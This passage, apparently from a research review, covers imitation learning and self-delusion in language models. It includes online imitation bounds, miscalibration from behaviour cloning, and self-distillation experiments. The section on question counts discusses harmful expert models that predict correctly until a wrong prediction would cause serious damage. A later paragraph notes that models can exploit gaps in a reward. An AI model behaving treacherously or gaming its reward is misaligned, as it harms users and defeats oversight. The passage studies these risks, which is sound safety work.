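Most of these methods rely on many practice episodes, each with a newly drawn context. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) considers a learner that gets only one attempt, in an environment that never resets. The paper compares it to a driving system that has only one car and can't replace it after a crash. The learner may hand any decision over to the expert, but should need to do so less often over time.

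The learner starts with a list of possible models of the expert, each with a prior probability. It then repeats these steps:

1. Update the probability of each model, using only the actions that the expert chose.
2. Rank the models by probability, and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and the models above it.
3. Take each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
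4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the expert to choose.

Suppose one model gives slow driving a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6. The learner then drives slowly with probability 0.6, drives fast with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If both models gave the same probabilities, the learner would never ask.

The update in the first step is

$$P(m \mid h_t) \propto P(m)\prod_{i\in E_t} m(a_i \mid h_i),$$

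where $m$ is a model of the expert and $E_t$ is the set of steps before $t$ at which the expert chose the action. The learner's own actions stay in the history, but the product skips them, so they never count as evidence about the expert. The interventional policy learns about the context from outcomes. This learner instead learns about the expert from the expert's choices.

Cohen and colleagues prove several guarantees, all of which assume that the list includes the true model of the expert. If $w$ is that model's prior probability, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$, then

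$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

An infinite sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the learner asks less and less often, although it may never stop. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model is always among those the learner keeps. In that case, the learner's action probabilities converge to the expert's. Events that would be extremely unlikely if the expert were acting also remain unlikely when the learner acts.

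These guarantees are numerically very weak. With two actions, $w$ = 10%, and $\alpha$ = 0.1%, the bound on the sum is about 500 billion. The bound on unlikely events is uninformative, even for a single step, unless the event has a probability below about $10^{-3456}$ under the expert. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $w$ a weakness of their approach and don't know whether better bounds are possible.

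In the simulated example, the learner did much better than the bounds guarantee. An assistant at a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The learner started with 531,441 possible models of the assistant. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

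### How many questions the learner must ask

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the burden of asking the expert in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the result. He was concerned about harmful models that predict the expert correctly until a wrong prediction would do serious damage.

In his example, there are $N$ equally probable models, only one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On each decision but one, a different harmful model is the only one that recommends against the right action. On the remaining decision, every harmful model recommends the same catastrophic action, and only the correct model recommends against it. The learner always sees one model disagree with all the others, so it can't tell which decision is dangerous and has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w$,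 and Christiano expected $w$ to be extremely small for a detailed model of a person.

Cohen agreed that the method can't do better in this case, but considered the case unrealistic, at least early on. Most wrong models would make mistakes on the first few observations, so each observation might eliminate half of them. The number of questions would then grow only with the logarithm of $1/w$.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, replied to Christiano by sketching a different rule for when the learner should ask. She assumed that the correct model has a prior probability of at least $\delta$ and that all the harmful models together have at most $\epsilon$. In her simplified version, each model predicts one of two actions with certainty. The learner discards models with a prior probability below $\delta$ and adds up the probability of the remaining models that predict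 each action. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than $\epsilon$, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks. The harmful models can't produce a difference larger than $\epsilon$ by themselves.

At first, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the remaining probability. This phase takes about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ questions. After that, each answer eliminates at least one model whose probability is at least $\delta$, so the learner needs at most about $\epsilon/\delta$ more questions. If $\delta$ is 0.01% and $\epsilon$ is 1%, the total is roughly 107 questions, compared with 10,000 if the learner needed $1/\delta$.

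Christiano accepted that this resolved the issue for people who act deterministically, and guessed that people who act partly at random would require about $(\epsilon/\delta)^2$ questions. But he thought there was a significant chance that $\epsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, in which case the number of questions would still be impractically large. Cohen thought it more likely that the correct model would be simpler than the harmful ones.

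### When the expert has private information

Cohen and colleagues' setting doesn't fit an expert who keeps receiving private information. Their definitions make the expert's action probabilities depend only on the history, which the learner also sees. Private information that never changes causes no difficulty, because each possible value of it is another model of the expert. For example, if the correct slot-machine arm never changes, a few questions will reveal which arm the expert prefers.

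Now suppose someone hides the prize again before every choice between the two boxes, and the expert always knows where it is. The learner sees the expert open each box half the time, so a model that gives each box a probability of 1/2 predicts the expert as well as the learner's information allows. As the learner rules out the competing models, it asks less and less often and opens boxes at random. It then finds a frog half the time, although the expert never does.

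This doesn't contradict the guarantee about unlikely events, because that guarantee assumes an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. Here, a box always contains the prize when the expert picks it, but only half the time when the learner does.

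## Language models and other agents built from predictors

A language model is first trained to predict text that people wrote, by minimising the log-loss on each next token (a word or a piece of one). This is behavioural cloning in which each token is an action, the text so far is the history, and the hidden context is whatever the writer knew, saw or wanted but did not write down.

When a language model only predicts text that people wrote, it correctly treats their words as evidence of what they knew. But when it generates text, it samples each word from its own predictions, adds that word to the history, and predicts the next one as if a person had chosen it.

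### Four words, one of them the model's own

*Shaking the foundations* works through a very short conversation. A user enters the word $w_1$, the model generates $w_2$, the user enters $w_3$, and the model has to predict $w_4$. The hidden context $c$ is something the people who wrote the training text had access to and the model doesn't, such as an intention or a fact. The prediction averages over it:

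$$p(w_4\mid w_1,w_2,w_3)=\sum_c p(w_4\mid w_1,w_2,w_3,c)\;p(c\mid w_1,w_2,w_3).$$

If people had written all three words, the belief about $c$ would be

$$p(c\mid w_1,w_2,w_3)\propto p(c)\,p(w_1\mid c)\,p(w_2\mid w_1,c)\,p(w_3\mid w_1,w_2,c).$$

Since the model wrote $w_2$ without knowing $c$, the correct belief leaves out one factor:

$$p(c\mid w_1,do(w_2),w_3)\propto p(c)\,p(w_1\mid c)\,p(w_3\mid w_1,w_2,c).$$

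The model's word still appears in the factor for $w_3$, because the user was replying to it.

The paper opens with an imagined conversation about a fast-food menu. The model says the menu has cheeseburgers, the customer says it has tacos instead, and the model agrees. When the customer asks again, the model says cheeseburgers again.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the menu has one dish, equally likely to be cheeseburgers or tacos. In the training text, staff name the right dish 95% of the time, and customers who name a dish are right 80% of the time, whatever the staff told them. The model picks "cheeseburgers" at random and the customer replies "tacos". The model treats its own answer as 19-to-1 evidence for cheeseburgers and the correction as only 4-to-1 evidence for tacos, so it gives cheeseburgers a probability of 83%. That would be correct if the first answer had come from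 someone who had read the menu. Because the model's answer was a random guess, it should be ignored, which makes the probability 20%.

As a remedy, *Shaking the foundations* suggests treating observed and self-chosen actions as different symbols. In a conversation, this would have to cover every word, because nobody knows in advance which party will write which words. Chat systems mark who wrote each turn, but the mark helps only if the training data include the model's own turns and show what to predict after them.

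### Guessing the author of a paper

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper. It lacks this information and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, its input contains a sentence that names Maxwell as the author. Because most people who write such a sentence have checked, the model may infer that Maxwell is the author and base the rest of its answer on that.

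A model that guesses among 50 equally plausible author names is right 2% of the time. If people who name an author are right 95% of the time, the model then assigns its guess a 95% probability of being right.

Repeating the name shouldn't add much to a good predictor's confidence, because a writer who has named Maxwell once will usually keep naming him, right or wrong. The slot-machine expert, by contrast, made a new choice at every pull, so each pull was new evidence about the right arm.

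Sticking to an earlier choice is also often correct. In a story, the writer chooses a character's name, and later sentences should keep it. Facts are different because they don't depend on what the writer chose. As long as no outside input interrupts, a perfect predictor's text has the same distribution as human text, so an answer about Maxwell can read exactly like one from somebody who knew, but it is true far less often. If a search result then names a different author, the model gives it too little weight, as it did with the customer's correction.

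A user might ask the model why it named Maxwell and get a reason that a well-informed writer would give. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns against taking such an explanation as proof that the reason existed earlier. In its example, a guessing game, the user asks after several turns which number the model originally chose, and the model may produce a number only when asked. Here the user makes the mistaken inference, by treating a later statement as evidence of an earlier choice.

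### Copying the confidence of someone better informed

In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao argues that behavior cloning gives a model the wrong level of confidence whenever it has more or less information than the person it copies. For example, someone who knows a fact doesn't ask about it, so a model trained to copy that person learns not to output such questions, even when it lacks the fact.

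Suppose a ticket clerk knows the home station of 95% of callers and asks the other 5%. A clone trained on transcripts doesn't remember the callers as the clerk does, but it also asks only 5% of them and names a station for the rest. If callers are evenly split between two stations, the clone names the wrong one for 47.5% of all callers, in the same assured tone as the clerk.

This happens because a clone averages the expert's choices over the possible contexts. Drawing an action from that average is equivalent to guessing the context and then acting as if the clone had seen it. Gao's main concern is that the model gives no warning when it guesses. A developer could try to supply everything the human knew, but much of that knowledge is implicit, and the model guesses whatever is missing.

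If the model has more knowledge than the human, it makes the opposite error. It collects information it doesn't need, then ignores it and makes a decision as poor as the human's. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it wastes resources and can make the model look less capable than it is. One model can make both errors in different subjects.

Unequal reasoning ability has the same effect as unequal information. In Gao's example, the human and the model see the same problem, and either can use a calculator for a small penalty. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and using the calculator subtracts 0.05. A person who gets 98% of sums right in their head should not use the calculator. A model that clones that person will never use it either, even if the model gets only 60% right unaided and should always use it.

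Gao's problem only partly overlaps with self-delusion. Switching to the interventional policy would keep the clerk's clone from becoming confident in its guess, but it wouldn't make the clone ask more often or make the car on the icy road test its brakes.

Gao thinks reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise a reward, could fix this problem. An overconfident model receives less reward than one whose confidence matches its knowledge, so training pushes it towards the right level of confidence. This depends on the reward, however. If a wrong answer and a question to the user both receive zero reward, the model loses nothing by guessing.

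Gao's objection to reinforcement learning is that a good reward is hard to write down or learn. A model can exploit any gap between the reward and what its designers wanted, in ways that are harder to foresee than a clone's errors. Developers commonly clone first and then apply a limited amount of reinforcement learning, and Gao thinks this combination could have the problems of either method, both or neither. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the cloned model, but the usual penalty discourages corrections to the model's confidence as much as any other change. Gao suggests looking for a penalty that applies only weakly to such corrections and strongly to all other changes.

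Gao attributes false statements by GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, to this miscalibration, and expects it to persist in superhuman models trained the same way. The post contains arguments for this but no measurements. A model can also state falsehoods because its training text contained them or because it predicts badly.

### When the hidden variable is the actor's skill

A model trained on the behaviour of many people also has to infer what sort of person is acting. Douglas and colleagues show that this can make the model too cautious, because it chooses each action as if a less competent player would choose the later ones. They call this problem predictor-policy incoherence.

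They illustrate it with a three-round game in which the player lays a diamond or a heart each round. Laying three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they lay next. A player who starts with a diamond but later lays a heart always loses.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose every card at random. Half of them open with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to complete the set, so 1/8 of all games are wins that began with a diamond. The other half open with a heart and win half the time, which makes 1/4 of all games. So only a third of the winners opened with the best card:

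$$P(\text{diamond first}\mid \text{win})=\frac{1/8}{1/8+1/4}=\frac13.$$

A model that imitates winners therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it opens with a diamond, it plays two more diamonds and wins, because every winner who opened with a diamond did the same. Its first choice doesn't account for this, because it reflects how the random players continued, and they played much worse than the model will.

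The random players are all equally unskilled, so here the first card is not evidence of skill. If one player in ten always plays three diamonds and the rest play at random, opening with a diamond is evidence of skill. But only 18% of diamond openings come from the skilled players, so a diamond opening wins 39% of the time, compared with 50% for a heart. Among winners, 49% opened with a diamond.

Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects the error. The model wins every game it opens with a diamond and half the games it opens with a heart, so each round of retraining on only the wins doubles the odds that it opens with a diamond.

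| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model that imitates their wins | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |
| After four rounds | 89% | 94% |

For a game with a single move, $k$ rounds of keeping only the wins give

$$\pi_k(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,P(\text{win}\mid a)^k,$$

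so the best action eventually crowds out the others. Douglas and colleagues extend this to longer games by working backwards. The last move improves regardless of the earlier ones, and once the later moves are good, the records show the true value of the earlier ones. This is how they prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy. Besides a fully visible game and a starting policy that tries every action, the proof requires a fixed number of steps and a reward of 0 or 1 that depends only on the final situation and action.

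The starting policy has to try every action because a discarded action is never tried again. If the model in the second row always played the likelier card, it would open only with hearts, win half its games, and produce no diamond openings to learn from. Convergence can also be slow. If one move wins 51% of the time and another 50%, it takes about 230 rounds to shift the odds toward the better move by a factor of 100.

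To test retraining, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. They then had it imitate winners against an opponent that moved at random, and fine-tuned it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. They measured incoherence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's moves when imitating winners and when imitating players in general.

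| Model imitating winners | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, mostly in the first round. Incoherence fell and then rose again, and when the model moved first, incoherence ended slightly higher than it began. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. But the experiment is stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by reducing incoherence.

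Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may explain why language models need careful prompting to perform well. A prompt that implies a skilled writer changes the model's prediction of everything that follows. They didn't test this explanation on a language model.

### Asking a predictor for a good result

The model in the card game chose its moves by conditioning on a win. Researchers use the same technique more widely, labelling each record with its result and then having the model generate actions associated with a good result. *Shaking the foundations* points out that choosing the goal is an action. If the model updates on the chosen goal as though it were an observation, it learns something false about the hidden context.

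Suppose a mountain pass is clear on 30% of days. Drivers who take it arrive on time if it is clear and never if it is blocked. Drivers who take the valley road arrive on time 40% of the time, whether or not the pass is clear. Local drivers know whether the pass is clear, and they take it when it is clear and the valley road when it is blocked. In the records, 30% of all trips are punctual trips over the pass and 28% are punctual trips by the valley road, so the pass accounts for 52% of punctual trips.

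| How a model without local knowledge chooses | Takes the pass | Arrives on time |
|---|---|---|
| Copies all trips | 30% | 37% |
| Copies trips that arrived on time | 52% | 35% |
| Takes the commoner route among trips that arrived on time | 100% | 30% |
| Always takes the valley road | 0% | 40% |

Asking the model for a punctual trip makes it less punctual. In the records, arriving on time is evidence that the pass was clear, so the request makes the model act as if the pass is clear, whether or not it is. The same could happen when someone asks a language model for a correct answer. If correct answers in its training text mostly came from people who had looked them up, the request makes the model write like one of those people, even if it hasn't looked anything up.

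Retraining on real outcomes also helps here. When the model makes the trips itself, 30% of those over the pass arrive on time, compared with 40% of those by the valley road, so each round of retraining on only the punctual trips cuts the odds of taking the pass by a quarter.

### Errors that build on a model's earlier statements

A researcher trying to isolate self-delusion in a language model would have to keep the words the same and change only their source. The same guess could appear in a conversation as the model's own statement, an informed person's statement, or the result of a coin toss. The researcher would then add the same contrary evidence in each case and measure how far the model changed its answer. If the model is self-deluded, it should treat its own guess like the informed person's statement. None of the studies reviewed here runs such a test. Several report errors that fit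 the theory, but other causes could explain them.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, come closest to changing only a model's own past answers. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They scored each answer on whether it correctly updated the previous turn's total, so an inherited mistake didn't count as a new one.

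The more errors the researchers added to the history, the more new errors the models made. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct.

A predictor of human text has good reason to behave this way, because a page full of wrong sums usually comes from someone who is bad at sums. But the model is wrong to apply that inference to itself, because its own ability to add hasn't changed. This would be self-delusion, with the writer's reliability as the hidden variable. Sinha and colleagues suggest a more general explanation, which is that language models learn a task from examples in their input, and wrong answers are bad examples. In that case, it wouldn't matter who wrote the wrong answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it always placed the errors in the model's own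 turns.

Qwen3 versions that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers had trained these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation. The models also no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and neither did telling it to check its previous total. Deleting old turns helped, but only because this task needs nothing except the latest total.

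The evidence is rougher outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs from three tests of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this pattern, for instance because the agent kept repeating a mistake. An agent can repeat itself for many reasons, though, including not knowing what else to try. Sinha and colleagues also caution that whether a given step in these tasks was right is often a matter of opinion. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a similar finding by Laban and colleagues (2025) that models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

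### Learning from a teacher who has seen the answer

Self-distillation, a common way of training models on mathematics, deliberately recreates the gap between expert and learner. One copy of a model acts as the teacher and sees a problem together with its solution. Another copy sees only the problem and learns from the teacher.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing the solution changes the teacher's writing. On 100 problems, a model without the solution wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words of doubt such as "wait" and "perhaps" 183 times. With the full solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens, used such words 9 times, and was right 98% of the time instead of 30%.

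They then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other.

| Accuracy | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| After its own answers, written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| After its own answers, written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Every answer in both training sets was correct. Gao's argument predicts the fall in the last row for a student who copies the confidence of someone who already knows the answer. This is closer to the calculator example than the ticket office example, because the solution follows from the problem and so isn't strictly hidden, but the student can't find it quickly.

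The two training sets also differed in length by a factor of six. In addition, the damage may not require a teacher with extra information. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned four models on their own reasoning with the expressions of doubt suppressed. All four did worse on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The strongest model's score fell from 50% to 30%, and another's fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, or from five problems to one. Kim and colleagues also found that penalising ten words of doubt during reinforcement learning lowered accuracy, though by less than self-distillation did. So losing the habit of doubting one's work is harmful in itself, and learning from a teacher who has seen the solution is one way to lose it.

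In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token. This resembles counterfactual teaching, and in principle it removes self-delusion for the same reason.

It doesn't give the student the teacher's knowledge. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the best a student can do is to average the teacher's predictions over the solutions the teacher might have seen:

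$$p^\star(a\mid z)=\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\big[q(a\mid z,R)\big].$$

Here $z$ is the problem and the attempt so far, $R$ is the solution, and $q$ is the teacher. The remaining loss equals the information that the solution provides about the teacher's next token beyond what $z$ provides, and further training of the student cannot remove it. The averaged prediction is at least as spread out as the teacher's individual predictions are on average. But spreading probability over several confident next steps is different from writing a step that expresses doubt, so Gao's problem remains.

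The measurements are consistent with this. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model on-policy using a teacher that was also given the full solution, the model's accuracy on AIME24 fell by about 40%. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%.

Self-distillation isn't always harmful. On a set of chemistry questions, it beat reinforcement learning and produced much shorter answers. Kim and colleagues point out that the set has only six main types of question, and that the test uses the same types. A student can therefore learn what the teacher knew, and once it has, the confidence it copies from the teacher is appropriate.

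Hossain and colleagues studied where in an attempt the teacher's extra information matters. They cut off a student's attempt partway and let either the student or the teacher finish it. On attempts that had failed, the smallest teacher (1.7 billion parameters) reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. About 70% of ordinary training used attempts that never reached a correct answer.

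The OASIS method samples eight attempts per problem and trains only on the shortest one with a correct answer. It also replaces the teacher's written solution with another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one. The table gives the average gain over the untrained model on three mathematics competitions, in percentage points.

| Model size | Ordinary on-policy self-distillation | OASIS |
|---|---|---|
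| 1.7 billion | 3.05 | 3.64 |
| 4 billion | 1.98 | 3.84 |
| 8 billion | 0.14 | 3.19 |

This fits the idea that students learn best where the teacher's private information makes little difference. A simpler explanation is that OASIS trains only on complete attempts. At the smallest size, 62% of the student's attempts reached the length limit before giving an answer, so ordinary training seldom showed the student how to finish a solution. The teacher's advantage on failed attempts also shrinks from 40 points to 17 between the two smaller models. If private information were the main source of harm, ordinary training should do less damage as models grow, although a teacher with a smaller advantage also has less to offer.

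Another test suggests that larger students gain little from such a teacher. For each model, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) took about 150 attempts that had gone wrong and compared continuations picked by the student with those picked by a teacher that had seen the solution. The teacher's picks succeeded 5.7 points more often for the smallest model. For the two larger models, the differences were +0.7 and −1.2 points, too small to be reliable.

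*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) similarly distinguishes solving a problem with extra information from helping a student who won't have it. The rollouts it examined contain phrases such as "checking the private reasoning DAG", which refer to a solution plan that the student is not supposed to see. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, describes several remedies. One gives the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of a worked solution. Another ignores the teacher on any token where its prediction is too far from the student's.

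### Training a model on its own output

Douglas and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own output helps by reducing self-delusion and incoherence. The evidence from language models is compatible with this suggestion but doesn't establish it. The reasoning models that ignored their earlier mistakes had been trained with reinforcement learning on their own attempts, but they also differed from the ordinary models in what their context included from earlier turns. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers changed little, and reinforcement learning improved results slightly.

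Whether such training helps depends on where the correction comes from. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, checking the final answer supplies information the model didn't produce. Kim and colleagues also tried on-policy self-distillation with a teacher slowly updated to match the student. The student learned to write more confidently, the updated teacher then wrote even more confidently, and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher.
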